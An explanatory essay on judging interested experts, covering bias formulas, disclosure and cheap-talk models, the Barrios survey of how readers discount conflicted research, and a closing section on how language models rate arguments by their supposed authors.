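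Goldman argues that novices can use experts' track records, even though checking an expert's past answers seems to require expertise, because a question can be esoteric at one time and easy at another. Few people in 2000 could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to see whether there is one. Similarly, a car owner can tell whether a mechanic's repair worked. People who are repeatedly right about such things, when many wrong answers were possible, probably have real knowledge. They may also be able to vouch for others whose records nobody has checked.

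This works best when results are quick and visible. Motorists couldn't observe an outcome that would test Kehoe's claim about lead, and jurors can't investigate the records of the experts who testify before them. Track records are therefore often unavailable when a novice needs them. Goldman describes his conclusion as "a cause for neither elation nor gloom".

### What justifies calling someone biased?

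A possible interest is not enough by itself to justify discounting someone's testimony. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) examines what he calls debunking, in which a person gives less weight to the testimony of someone who disagrees because they think that person is biased. Trusting a biased person less is usually reasonable, but he thinks the claim that the person is biased is hard to justify, and he considers four ways to justify it.

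One way to argue that an opponent is biased is to reason that I am right, so my opponent is wrong, and since my opponent is intelligent and well informed, bias must explain the error. This reasoning would let anyone dismiss any critic, including critics who know far more. Another way is to point to evidence so strong that only a biased person could resist it. That may work against the Flat Earth Society, but most serious disputes don't have such evidence.

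A better method begins with a fact about the speaker. In an example Ballantyne takes from the philosopher David Christensen, you hear a school music contest and think Kirsten clearly played better than Aksel. The man next to you thinks the opposite, and then you learn he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without assuming your own is correct, because parents tend to overrate their children.

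Now suppose the father is a professional contest judge trained to avoid favouritism. It is no longer clear that he is biased. Ballantyne therefore requires reasons to believe that the factor tends to distort judgements of this kind, that it applies to this person, and that nothing counteracts it. The listener must also have searched adequately for counteracting factors, since someone who hasn't looked could easily miss them. For a company's drug trial, comparisons of funded and independent studies are evidence of the general tendency, and the funding statement shows that it may apply. A reader should then check whether the investigators registered the trial in advance and whether anyone outside the company controlled the data.

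The remaining method is to examine myself, find no bias, and conclude that the other side must be biased. Ballantyne thinks we should rarely trust this. Psychologists have found a "bias blind spot", a tendency to see more bias in other people than in oneself, and experts may be similarly lenient towards their own field. People look for their own bias through introspection, which seldom detects it, but judge others by their behaviour. They also readily suspect bias in people who disagree with them. In one experiment with American and Canadian students, opponents of the American president's decision to invade Iraq thought him more self-interested than supporters did.

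Ballantyne compares someone who worries about his own bias to a pilot flying above 10,000 feet. Lack of oxygen can ruin a pilot's reasoning without making it feel any different, so a pilot who worries about this needs an oxygen detector, because repeating her fuel calculation can't settle the matter. The person worried about bias likewise needs a check that doesn't depend on how fair he feels. Arguing against one's own view can backfire and leave people more convinced that they were right, though it is often recommended.

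The same test therefore applies to the person making the accusation. If a scientist at one drug company dismisses a rival's trial because industry paid for it, the objection also counts against the scientist's own trials. Ballantyne concludes that people can't dismiss as many opponents as they would like, and should hold many controversial beliefs less confidently.

His argument applies less strongly to financial conflicts than to ideological ones. Anyone can check records of payments, and researchers have measured how results differ with funding. He thinks it reasonable to discount climate scientists sponsored by the oil industry. Nobody has a comparable record of which side's political convictions distort its judgement more, so people tend to rely on introspection, where the blind spot is most harmful.

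### Dismissing anything as filtered

A listener can also discount evidence without accusing the expert of bias. Ballantyne notes that a juror may give an expert less weight because a lawyer searched for someone who would support the client. The expert may be sincere, but the jury doesn't hear from the experts the lawyer rejected.

This objection is legitimate, but it can be raised against almost any argument, because everyone who argues for a conclusion selects what to include. Yudkowsky warns in *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* that learning about biases can give people more ways to reject whatever they don't want to believe. He cites evidence that politically knowledgeable people are more prone to some biases, because they can think of more objections to facts that don't suit them. Someone who calls industry studies filtered but never asks how a campaign group chose its studies has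 the same problem.

One check is to ask whether you would have raised the objection if the same speaker, with the same sponsor, had reached the opposite conclusion. Another is to separate the speaker's choice of evidence from the evidence itself. For example, a defence lawyer might show the jury a passport stamp placing the client abroad on the day of the crime. The lawyer was paid to find it and would have kept quiet about a stamp that hurt the client, but if the stamp is genuine, the client was still abroad.

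## How much weight should an interested expert's report lose?

A jury can examine a passport stamp for itself, so the lawyer's fee doesn't change what the stamp proves. A drug trial or a safety assessment is harder to separate from the people who produced it, so a reader who learns of a conflict of interest has to estimate how much weight the report still deserves. Statisticians and economists have built models for this, but their answers vary widely, mainly because they disagree about whether an interested expert can distort results or only leave things out.

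### A formula for biased studies

Barrios and colleagues calculate the discount with a formula adapted from Ioannidis's *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005). The formula gives the post-study probability, which is the chance that a claim is true once a study has reported a statistically significant result in its favour. Without bias, this probability depends on three quantities. The prior, π, is the probability that the claim was true before the study. The power, 1 − β, is the chance that the study detects a real effect. The significance level, α, is the chance that the study reports an effect when none exists.

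Suppose researchers test 1,000 claims, of which 300 are true, with a power of 0.8 and the usual significance level of 0.05. They will confirm 240 of the true claims. They will also wrongly confirm 35 of the 700 false ones, so 240 of their 275 positive findings are right, or 87%. In general,

post-study probability = (1 − β)π ÷ [(1 − β)π + α(1 − π)]

Bias enters as u, the share of results that should have been negative but that researchers report as positive anyway. If u is 0.3, they report positive results for 18 of the 60 true claims that their studies missed. They do the same for about 200 of the 665 false claims that their studies had correctly failed to confirm. That makes 258 right findings and about 235 wrong ones, and the post-study probability falls to 52%. The formula becomes

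post-study probability = [(1 − β)π + uβπ] ÷ [(1 − β)π + uβπ + (α + u(1 − α))(1 − π)]

Barrios and colleagues describe conflicted studies as "u percent more likely" to report a significant result, which makes the bias sound milder than it is. When u is 0.3, a conflicted study of a useless drug has a 33.5% chance of reporting a significant result, instead of 5%.

The fall from 87% to 52% is a discount of 40% on their scale, but that figure applies only to this prior. The same bias costs a surprising claim much more than a plausible one:

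| Probability before the study | After an unbiased positive study | After a positive study with u = 0.3 | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 12% | 74% |
| 30% | 87% | 52% | 40% |
| 90% | 99% | 96% | 3% |

In every row the likelihood ratio falls from 16 (0.8/0.05) to about 2.6 (0.86/0.335), so it measures the bias's effect on the study better than the percentage discount does. The percentage scale is also odd. When u is 1, every study comes out positive, so a reader who started at 30% should stay there. The fall from 87% to 30% is a discount of only 66%, yet Barrios and colleagues say a paper can no longer shift anyone's beliefs when the discount is 100%. A discount of 100% would leave the reader certain that the paper's claim was false.

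A reader may also have allowed for bias before learning who paid. Suppose that 40% of the positive findings in a field come from conflicted authors. A reader who doesn't know whether a particular author is conflicted should give the finding a 73% chance of being true, the weighted average of 52% for conflicted authors and 87% for independent ones. Learning of a conflict should then lower this to 52%, a smaller drop than if the reader had started at 87%, and learning that there is no conflict should raise it to 87%. Independent authors therefore lose credibility too when readers can't tell who is conflicted.

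### Why a bigger study doesn't help

Even if a sponsor's trial is so large that chance errors are negligible, bias still limits how much it can show, as Ioannidis (2007) pointed out in a reply to critics. If a study never misses a real effect and never finds a false one by chance, the likelihood ratio is 1/u. With u at 0.3, the ratio can't exceed 3.3, and a reader who began with 30% confidence in the finding can't get past 59%.

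Goodman and Greenland (2007) objected that the argument depended mostly on the assumed bias. Even a u of 0.1, which Ioannidis treated as minimal, cuts the likelihood ratio in the example from 16 to 5.7. They also complained that the calculation uses only whether a result passed the significance threshold, not how far past it went. Ioannidis answered that the equations work with any threshold and that many studies have documented strong bias.

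That answer doesn't fully meet the objection. If researchers' bias consists of nudging borderline results past the significance threshold, they will rarely produce an overwhelming result, yet the formula assumes that they can do so just as easily. Goodman and Greenland are right about this kind of bias. But a company that tests its drug against a weak competitor can get an overwhelming result that is still misleading, and the limit seems about right for bias of that second kind.

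The formula also treats each claim as either true or false, an assumption that *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* examines. Sponsorship often leads to an inflated estimate of a real effect rather than a report of an effect that doesn't exist. Based on Oostrom's averages for psychiatric drugs, a reader should lower a sponsored estimate of 0.52 standard deviations to about 0.35, but needn't doubt that the drug works.

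### Honest experts and bought ones

The same arithmetic applies to testimony. Suppose a company's expert reports on whether its product is safe, and a listener initially thinks it equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Half of such experts are honest and are right 80% of the time. The other half say the product is safe whatever they find. The listener can't tell which kind of expert is reporting.

| Report | Chance of it if the product is safe | Chance of it if the product is unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Listener should end at |
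|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% safe |
| Unfavourable | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.25 | 20% safe |

A favourable report from an expert known to be honest would have raised the listener's probability to 80%, so the mixture of experts has removed most of the report's force. An unfavourable report keeps its full force because only honest experts make one. It lowers the probability to 20%, just as it would if the expert were known to be honest.

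This is Ioannidis's formula again, with u equal to 0.5 and an error rate of 20% in each direction. Bias multiplies the chance of an unfavourable report by 1 − u whether the claim is true or false, so that factor cancels and the result is the same however many experts are bought, unless all of them are.

A listener therefore discards good evidence by trusting a conflicted expert less regardless of what the report concludes. The people whom Barrios and colleagues surveyed mostly avoided this mistake. When a study of a ride-sharing company relied on private data, they cut their trust by 27% if it favoured the industry and by 13% if it didn't. Under this model the second cut should have been zero, although respondents may have disliked data that nobody else could check.

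### Testimony against interest

An unfavourable report from a company's own expert is testimony against interest, meaning that it harms the interests of the witness or the witness's sponsor. People often treat such testimony as stronger than ordinary testimony. In the example it is only as strong as an honest expert's, but a different kind of bias would justify the extra weight. Suppose no expert is bought, but all of them are reluctant to condemn the product and do so only when the evidence is overwhelming, which happens for 40% of unsafe products and 2% of safe ones. An unfavourable report is then 20 times as likely if the product is unsafe, and the listener should put the probability that it is safe at about 5%.

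If listeners trust experts more for making concessions, experts have a reason to make them. In the example with bought experts, a favourable report should lower the listener's estimate that the expert is honest from 50% to 33%, while an unfavourable one proves honesty. A bought expert who expects to testify again might therefore concede a minor point now to be believed on a major one later. Suppose that bought experts give an unfavourable report 20% of the time, regardless of the facts. An unfavourable report should then leave the listener 29% confident in the claim, instead of 20%. The report is still useful evidence about the claim, but it no longer proves that the expert is honest.

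Concern for reputation can also make experts more truthful. *Good Lies* (Pavesi and Scotti, 2017) shows that an expert who cares enough about seeming skilled and unbiased may report honestly. But the listener then learns nothing about the expert's bias, which may matter more in a later decision.

Interested parties sometimes admit faults as part of a sales pitch. *Strategic Argumentation* mentions an advertisement for the database dBase IV that admitted the program cost more than competing products and handled errors less well. These admissions were presumably true, but they served the seller's interest if they made customers readier to believe the rest of the advertisement. A listener can reasonably accept the admitted faults and still discount the praise.

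A report can also hurt one interest while serving another. The Harvard nutrition group's finding against saturated fat dismayed the group's dairy sponsor but then attracted funding from the sugar industry. There is no sign that the group planned this, but someone who asked only whether the finding hurt the sponsor would have missed that another industry stood to gain. Similarly, a company that announces the dangers of its old product may have a patented replacement to sell.

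### Evidence that someone has selected

Unlike the experts discussed so far, who gave a verdict, many interested experts present genuine evidence but leave some out. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky describes a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The law forbids him to lie but lets him omit facts. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds really are more likely to have blue stamps. If the buyer takes each true statement at face value, an arguer with enough facts to choose from can make the buyer believe almost anything.

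Yudkowsky's solution is to treat the statement, and not just the fact it reports, as the evidence. He illustrates this with a coin that is equally likely to be biased towards heads (landing heads two-thirds of the time) or towards tails (landing heads one-third of the time). Someone flips it ten times and says that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. He says that the chance of a heads-biased coin could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to mention. The arithmetic bears him out:

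| How the speaker chose what to report | Chance that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Picked three flips in advance and reported them whatever they were | 89% |
| Wanted to suggest heads, and would name three heads whenever there were at least three | 59% |
| Reported every head there was | 6% |

The statement is true in all three cases. In the last one it is strong evidence for tails, because it implies that the other seven flips were tails.

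Listeners rarely know an expert's rule for choosing what to mention, but they can often tell whether they have already heard the other side. Yudkowsky argues that people who know a dispute well have little reason to suspect that a one-sided argument omits facts they don't already know, so they should give its facts full weight. Someone new to the dispute who has heard only one side should be much more careful.

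### When a weak argument backfires

If an advocate has every reason to present their best evidence, a weak case suggests that they had nothing better. A weak argument for a conclusion can therefore count against it. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect, and Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested when it occurs.

They invented a game in which a judge must decide whether five hidden sticks, each one to nine inches long, average more than five inches. A contestant who can see all five wants the judge to say yes, and may reveal one stick. If the contestant reveals a six-inch stick, that suggests the answer is no, even though the stick is longer than five inches. A contestant who wanted a yes would have shown the longest stick, so the other four are probably no longer than six inches. If those four are equally likely to be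 any length from one to six inches, all five will average only about four.

The researchers first asked each of 723 participants which stick a contestant would show. About two-thirds expected the strongest one. When they later acted as judges and saw weak evidence, their belief in the contestant's side fell to about 35 on a scale where 50 was neutral, while the other participants stayed at 50. This is good evidence that the effect depends on what listeners expect of the speaker, though people who expected weaker sticks may also have paid less attention.

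A ratio below 1 is right here because the judge knows that the contestant saw all the sticks, could show any of them and wanted to win. Experts outside the game may be bad at arguing, or may not have found the best evidence. Barnett and colleagues add that a speaker may avoid the strongest arguments to seem neutral if listeners are unsure whether the speaker has an agenda. A weak argument from a company's first spokesman on television is therefore poor evidence against the company, much poorer than a weak case from its lawyers after years of litigation.

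### Forcing disclosure by assuming the worst

The same suspicion, taken further, can make an interested party reveal everything, a process economists call unravelling. Suppose every furnace has a certified efficiency rating from 1 to 10, all equally common, and a seller can show the certificate or keep quiet but can't forge one. If buyers assume that a furnace without a certificate is average, or 5.5, every seller with a 6 or better will show it. Buyers will then realise that the silent sellers have ratings from 1 to 5, which average 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 will show theirs too. By the same reasoning, sellers with a 3 and then those with a 2 will show theirs, until only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain by doing so.

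Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out the truth. They found that a sufficiently sceptical listener may not need competition, because one interested party will disclose everything. But the listener must be able to verify what is disclosed, and must know which conclusion the party favours and which facts are relevant. If the listener is naive or poorly informed, competition doesn't generally bring out the truth either, though it can help when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

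The last of those requirements is hard for an outsider to meet. A furnace buyer knows that efficiency ratings exist, but *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a more typical salesman, who shows a chart on which one model has the lowest lifetime cost. The buyer may not know what else to ask for. Muskie couldn't hold the lack of a study on small doses of lead against Kehoe unless he knew such a study was possible.

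The listener also has to be sure that the expert has the information. Suppose half of the furnace sellers never had their furnaces rated and can't prove that they weren't. A seller with a rating of 4 or less can then stay silent and pass for one of them, and the buyer's best estimate for a silent seller's furnace is about 4.6. This is one reason to register drug trials. Once a trial is on a public list, its sponsor can't pretend to have no result to report, and readers can assume the worst if none appears.

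Disclosure can also be expensive, and then adding a rival expert may leave the listener worse informed. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, consider an expert deciding whether to pay to publish a mildly favourable finding. If the expert stays silent, the listener will think the truth is less favourable than it is. But if a rival will also give evidence, the expert can expect that evidence to correct some of the mistake, and so has less reason to pay. The listener may then lose more information from the first expert's silence than the rival's evidence provides. This can happen even if the two experts want opposite conclusions, which is a problem for the theory behind adversarial trials.

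The effect reverses if hiding evidence, rather than disclosing it, costs money. In 2015, for example, American regulators fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of claims of death and injury. An expert who hides bad news then has to expect a rival's evidence to undo some of the benefit, so each additional expert makes the others more forthcoming. If neither disclosure nor concealment costs anything, rivals don't change what an expert reveals. It therefore seems better to punish concealment before adding opposing experts.

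Listeners also have a reason not to consult only experts who already agree with them. In *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009), an adviser whose opinion differs more from the listener's works harder to find evidence but reveals less of what they find.

### When nobody can check

Many expert judgements come without proof that a listener can check. Economists call a claim "cheap talk" if it is free to make and nobody can verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a listener can learn from cheap talk.

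Suppose a consultant knows the level of some risk, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and always wants the client to think it is 10 points higher than it is. If the client subtracts 10 from whatever the consultant says, a consultant who expects this will add 20. A client who expects that will subtract 20, and so on, so the client can't believe any exact number the consultant gives.

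The client can believe a vague statement. Suppose the consultant says only whether the risk is below or above 30. The client will then guess 15 or 65, the middle of each range. If the true level is 20, the consultant wants the client to think 30, and 15 is closer to that than 65, so the honest answer serves the consultant best. If the level is exactly 30, the consultant wants the client to think 40, which is equally far from both guesses. So the consultant never has a reason to lie, but the client learns very little.

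How much the client can learn depends on how far apart the client's and consultant's interests are. If the consultant wanted to exaggerate by only 1 point, up to seven ranges would be believable. At 25 points or more, none would be, and the client would learn nothing by asking. Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that this sort of talk is more informative when the two parties' preferences are closer. Sceptical listeners can't force the expert to reveal more, as they could with the furnaces, because silence is no more suspicious than speech when the expert can make any claim without penalty.

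The two models suggest that knowing whether anyone can check an expert's claim is often more useful than knowing how large the fee was. A badly conflicted expert who has to hand over the data may be more informative than a mildly conflicted one who offers only an opinion. Even an unreliable check can help. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2019) study a sponsor who commissions a report and sometimes influences it. They find that the reader can be better off when the sponsor has more influence, though this depends on how sponsors respond to doubt.

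### Direction, size and frequency

All of these calculations require an estimate of the bias's direction, size and frequency. Direction is usually the easiest to learn, and knowing it makes a big difference. If half of the experts in the product-safety example were partisans but equally likely to be on either side, the listener should end at 65% after a favourable report and 35% after an unfavourable one. If the listener knows that all the partisans favour the company, these figures become 60% and 20%, so the favourable report is slightly less informative and the unfavourable one much more so.

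The size of the bias is harder to estimate, but Cochrane's comparison of sponsored and independent trials gives a rough idea. To raise the number of favourable conclusions from 50 in every 100 trials to 67, bias would have to turn 17 of the 50 unfavourable conclusions into favourable ones, so u would be about 0.34, close to the value in the example. But if only 30 of every 100 independent trials were favourable, the same relative increase would imply a u of about 0.15. Confounding in the comparison could also make the estimate too high or too low.

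Frequency is the hardest to learn, and it doesn't matter for a single report. A u of 0.5 could mean that half of the experts are bought or that every expert gives in to the sponsor half the time, and in both cases a favourable report should take the listener from 50% to 60%. Frequency starts to matter when the same expert reports again. Suppose the expert runs a second, separate study of the product and the result is also favourable. If every expert gives in half the time, independently on each occasion, the listener should move to 69%. If half of the experts are bought, the listener should move only to 61%, because a bought expert would have produced both results whatever the facts were.

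## How much do people discount, and is it the right amount?

When most readers learn who paid for a study, they trust it less, without working out a likelihood ratio. Experiments can measure how much their trust falls. It is harder to tell whether it falls by the right amount, because that depends on how biased the study was.

### The survey of economists and the public

The most detailed measurements come from Barrios and colleagues, who surveyed three groups in autumn 2023. After dropping people who failed an attention check, they had answers from 469 leading economists (members of selective research networks or of a Chicago expert panel), 777 other academic economists and 1,280 American adults from a representative sample.

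Each respondent read nine invented cases in random order, seven from economics and two from science. Each case began with a finding, such as that a ride-sharing company did a city more good than harm, and respondents rated on a five-point scale how much they believed it. They then learned something about the author or the data and said how it changed their trust. Barrios and colleagues had told them that the articles were of high quality and had passed peer review at a reputable journal and, in nearly every case, that the author had disclosed the conflict. A fall in trust should therefore reflect the conflict, not a suspicion that the author had hidden it or done sloppy work.

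Trust fell by 28% on average. In the economics cases it fell by 34% among the public, 29% among ordinary economists and 25% among leading ones. In the science cases all three groups cut their trust by 42% to 44%.

| What respondents learned | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| The company that supplied the data could review the paper and control which findings came out | −52% |
| The firm that tested a house and found it safe worked for the company behind a nearby industrial accident | −51% |
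| The author took a $1 million consulting fee from a firm with a stake in the result | −44% |
| The author took a $10,000 consulting fee from such a firm | −37% |
| The author of a paper calling chief executives underpaid was seeking a seat on a corporate board | −42% |
| The same author joined a board two years after the paper came out | −30% |
| The author had earned $400,000 as an expert witness for a private company | −36% |
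| The author had earned $400,000 as an expert witness for the Justice Department | −21% |
| The company that supplied the data had waived its right to review the paper | +12% |

A hundredfold increase in the fee lowered trust in the author by only seven more points. Barrios and colleagues think this fits motivated reasoning better than the idea that researchers sell their results. But the survey measured what readers believe, not what authors do. Each respondent also saw only one amount, so someone shown a $10,000 fee may not have thought of it as small.

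Control over data mattered more to readers than money did. Waiving the right to review raised trust mainly among economists, by about 20%. The public's trust rose by only 3%, which could be due to chance.

Economists mostly did not discount findings that went against the author's interest. In one case, the author had written a book in favour of higher taxes. Economists' trust fell by 5% when the author's new paper agreed with the book and rose by 4% when it disagreed. The public's trust fell by 19% either way.

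Political donations reduced readers' trust unevenly. A Republican donor lost 32% of readers' trust by finding that access to abortion had no effect on women's earnings, but almost none by finding that it raised them. A Democratic donor lost 19% by finding that access raised earnings, the result that suited Democrats, and 13% by finding no effect.

### How firm are these numbers?

Respondents chose phrases, which Barrios and colleagues converted to percentages. They counted "somewhat undermines my trust" as a 20% fall in trust and "seriously undermines" as a 50% fall. When they had GPT-4 Omni, an OpenAI language model, convert the same phrases, the results were 50% and 75%. Equally defensible conversions could therefore have made the average fall much higher than 28%. Comparisons between conflicts of interest are safer, because the same conversion applies to all of them.

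The claim that a conflicted paper is worth only 61% of a clean one needs a further assumption, because readers' first ratings may already allow for a possible conflict. Barrios and colleagues had counted conflicts in 39% of papers in five years of the *American Economic Review*, and they assumed that readers expected the same share. This correction turns a 28% loss of trust into a 39% loss of value.

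But the researchers never asked respondents what share of papers they expected to have conflicts, and few members of the public are likely to have had a figure in mind. Chicago Booth's *Scholars’ Conflicts of Interest Matter* reports an earlier count that used a broad definition of conflict and put the share at 65%. If respondents expected that share, their answers would imply that they valued a conflicted paper at about 47% of a clean one. If they expected no conflicts, the figure would be 72%.

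Respondents also knew from the start that the survey was about conflicts of interest. Barrios and colleagues told them because anyone reading nine such cases would have noticed. This could bias the answers in either direction. People who expect a conflict may give a low first rating, which leaves less trust to lose. Someone who rates a paper, learns of a conflict and then has to rate it again may feel that the researchers want a lower answer. Trust fell by similar amounts in the first case and the last, which suggests that reading more cases didn't matter. But the introduction could still have affected the answers, since everyone read it before the first case.

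A different design would remove part of this problem. The AEA RCT Registry entry for *Norms and Practices in the Disclosure of Conflicts of Interest* (2023) describes a follow-up, added in January 2026, that would show 20,878 Americans one case each. Some would see the finding alone and others would see it with a disclosure, so nobody would have to revise an answer.

### Forgiving one's own field

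In two cases tested by Barrios and colleagues, an author's outside income reduced trust less among economists who specialised in the paper's field. For a paper on a trading strategy whose author had taken a $1 million consulting fee, trust fell by 15% among financial economists and 36% among industrial economists, who study competition between firms. For a paper on supermarket mergers whose author had earned $400,000 as a chain's expert witness, trust fell by 23% among industrial economists and 39% among financial economists.

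In an article for ProMarket, the researchers call this cognitive dissonance, meaning that economists recognise bias in other fields but excuse it among close colleagues. They had ruled out the possibility that insiders had already allowed for such conflicts. In that case, insiders should have trusted the papers less than outsiders did at the start, but they trusted them about as much, or more.

Another possible innocent explanation is that specialists who can judge a finding themselves have less need of the author's word, so the author's finances should matter less to them. The specialists' higher initial trust in some of the findings fits this too. Even if one group is wrong, the survey can't show whether insiders were too lenient or outsiders too harsh.

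The exact percentages are also uncertain. Only about 70 industrial economists took part, and the trading case came in six versions, so roughly a dozen of them can have read about the $1 million consulting fee. The fact that the same pattern appeared in both fields is more persuasive.

Economists' views of their own disclosures are harder to excuse. When asked whether they had adequately disclosed their own conflicts in the past, 78% said yes and 17% said mostly. When asked whether economists in general do so, 2% said yes and 43% said mostly, so some of them must be wrong about themselves or their colleagues.

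The researchers have interests of their own. One had a grant from a Brussels think tank to study access to data, and Zingales advises a financial startup. Zingales had also argued in 2013 that business interests can capture economists, so the survey supports a position he already held. The survey's respondents discounted a paper in a similar situation, one that agreed with its author's earlier book, by about 12%.

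### Doctors, reviewers and jurors

The survey gave readers a one-sentence finding and then drew their attention to a conflict. Professionals usually have more to go on.

Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, sent specialists in internal medicine abstracts of invented drug trials that varied in rigour and in who had funded them. The doctors recognised which trials were more rigorous and preferred the drugs tested in them. But the odds that they would prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the National Institutes of Health had. For example, if 50% of doctors would prescribe a drug after a government-funded trial, about 34% would prescribe it after an identical company-funded one.

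The penalty was about the same for rigorous trials as for poor ones. Some penalty is reasonable even for a rigorous trial, since a reader can't tell from an abstract whether the company left other trials unpublished. But good methods remove some of the ways a sponsor can influence a result, so the penalty should be smaller for more rigorous trials. A doctor who discounts every company trial equally will trust the best ones too little, and patients may miss a drug that works.

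By contrast, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) found no discounting in *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review*. In a trial with 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, they randomly chose which reviewers would see the authors' full disclosures. Reviewers who saw the disclosures gave an average quality score of 2.74 out of 5, and those who didn't gave 2.70. Even when the authors had declared a conflict, reviewers who knew about it scored the paper no lower.

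The reviewers weren't necessarily careless. They were scoring the quality of a manuscript they could read in full, and sponsored trials tend to do as well as others on the usual checks of method. A reviewer could reasonably give a sponsored trial full marks for quality and still doubt its conclusion. But an editor who relies on the scores won't learn of that doubt unless reviewers include it in their scores.

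Another study falls between these two. In *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?*, Leuz, Malani and colleagues (2023) examined more than 17,000 articles from seven medical journals. One of their tests looked at which articles a University of Chicago programme selected as important new research for family doctors. Disclosing industry ties lowered an article's chance of selection by 7% to 16.5%.

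Barrios and colleagues treat the lower chance of selection as a loss of trust, and suggest that the loss is smaller than their own figure partly because selectors fear offending powerful authors. But the two percentages measure different things. A selector might trust a major trial 30% less because of its funding and still think it important enough to recommend.

Barrios and colleagues also found that empirical papers in the *American Economic Review* averaged 209 citations if they had a conflict of interest and 186 if they didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Economists who say they distrust such papers evidently keep citing them. Some of those papers may deserve the citations, because researchers can use a company's private data to answer questions they couldn't answer with public data.

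Jurors' reactions to an expert's pay are closer to those of the survey's respondents. Cooper and Neuhaus (2000), in *The "Hired Gun" Effect*, found that mock jurors neither liked nor believed an expert who charged high fees and testified often. The effect appeared mainly when the testimony was hard to follow, which is when jurors have most reason to rely on facts about the witness. But the size of the fee is a poor guide, because both sides pay their experts and a sought-after specialist can charge more. In Murrie's experiment, the experts' scores depended on which side they thought had hired them, and a juror who looks only at the fee will miss that influence.

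### Does the discount match the bias?

Barrios and colleagues checked whether readers discount by the right amount by applying their formula to the comparison of central bankers' and academics' papers on quantitative easing. They calculated that a rational reader who learns that an author works for a central bank should cut their trust by 16%. The closest case in their survey was the Justice Department's expert witness, who also worked for a public employer. They report that trust fell by 14.5% in that case, and conclude that respondents discounted by close to the right amount.

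The match is much weaker than it looks. Barrios and colleagues set u, the share of negative results that bias turns positive, at 0.5, which is the gap between the two groups' rates of significant results. But half of the academics' papers found no significant effect on output, while all of the central bankers' papers found one, so u should be 1. With the other assumptions unchanged, the rational cut is 26%.

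Barrios and colleagues say that the survey figure of 14.5% comes from the version of the case that didn't mention the witness's pay, but they report a fall of only 8% for that version. The 14.5% is the average of that 8% and the 21% for the version that mentioned pay of $400,000. Based on the 8%, respondents seem to have discounted the government's expert too little, if the comparison is fair. It may not be, because testifying for an agency is different from grading one's own employer's policy, and the 8% depends on how the researchers translated phrases into percentages.

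Drug trials provide a second check. In the survey, trust in a paper on an Alzheimer's drug fell by about 35% when respondents learned that the drug's maker had paid the author or funded the research. Cochrane's comparison of conclusions implied a u of roughly 0.34 if half of independent trials are favourable. With that u, a reader who gave the drug an even chance of working before the trial should raise that to 94% after a positive independent trial but only to 70% after a positive sponsored one, so learning about the sponsor should lower the paper's credibility by 26%. For a reader who started at 10%, the figures are 64% and 21%, a drop of 68%. The 35% drop in the survey is too large for the first reader and only about half as large as it should be for the second.

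These calculations assume that neither reader suspected a sponsor beforehand. Even so, people who discount every paper by the same amount will tend to discount plausible findings too much and surprising ones too little.

For most of the other conflicts in the survey, there is nothing to check the answers against. Readers discounted a paper by 52% if the data's owner could review it. They may have been right, but Barrios and colleagues don't compare that figure with any measurement of how much review rights distort findings.

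In ProMarket, the researchers call for explicit discounts on conflicted papers in literature surveys, court proceedings and promotion decisions, and offer their results as a first estimate of how large the discounts should be. But the survey measured how much readers do discount, so using it to set how much they should discount assumes that readers already discount by the right amount.

### Language models as judges of sources

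Barrios and colleagues also put their cases to GPT-4 Omni, 1,000 times for each version, and used its answers as another benchmark. They report that the model responded much as economists did, except in the Alzheimer's case, but their detailed results contain other large differences. People cut their trust in a donor's study of abortion access by between 3% and 32%, depending on the author's party and the finding. The model's cuts ranged only from 20% to 23% across the same four combinations.

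GPT-4 Omni also erred about which findings to discount more. When a ride-sharing company had supplied the data, the model's trust fell by 43% if the finding favoured the company and by 49% if it didn't, whereas people's trust fell more when the finding was favourable. Where the model's answers did resemble people's, the resemblance is only weak evidence that either was rational, since the model learned from what people write.

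Newer models can also rate an argument differently depending on whether it fits its supposed author. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) describes a preregistered test that collected 2,976 ratings from six systems. Each system rated the strength of the same political arguments under different authors' names, in separate requests. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument 0.36 out of 1 under the name of CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 under College Republicans. A civil-rights argument received 0.74 and 0.72 under the same two names, whereas a general bias against CODEPINK would have lowered its scores on both arguments.

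The best explanation is that the model marked the argument down because CODEPINK seemed an unlikely author. A reader might reasonably doubt that CODEPINK wrote it, but the text was the same, so the reasoning was equally strong. If CODEPINK had written it, the argument might even deserve extra credit as testimony, because it went against the group's usual position. Loi notes that the test had no version without an author, so it can't show whether one name lowered the score or the other raised it. Two of the six systems, GPT-4o and an evaluator called Jev, showed only small effects.

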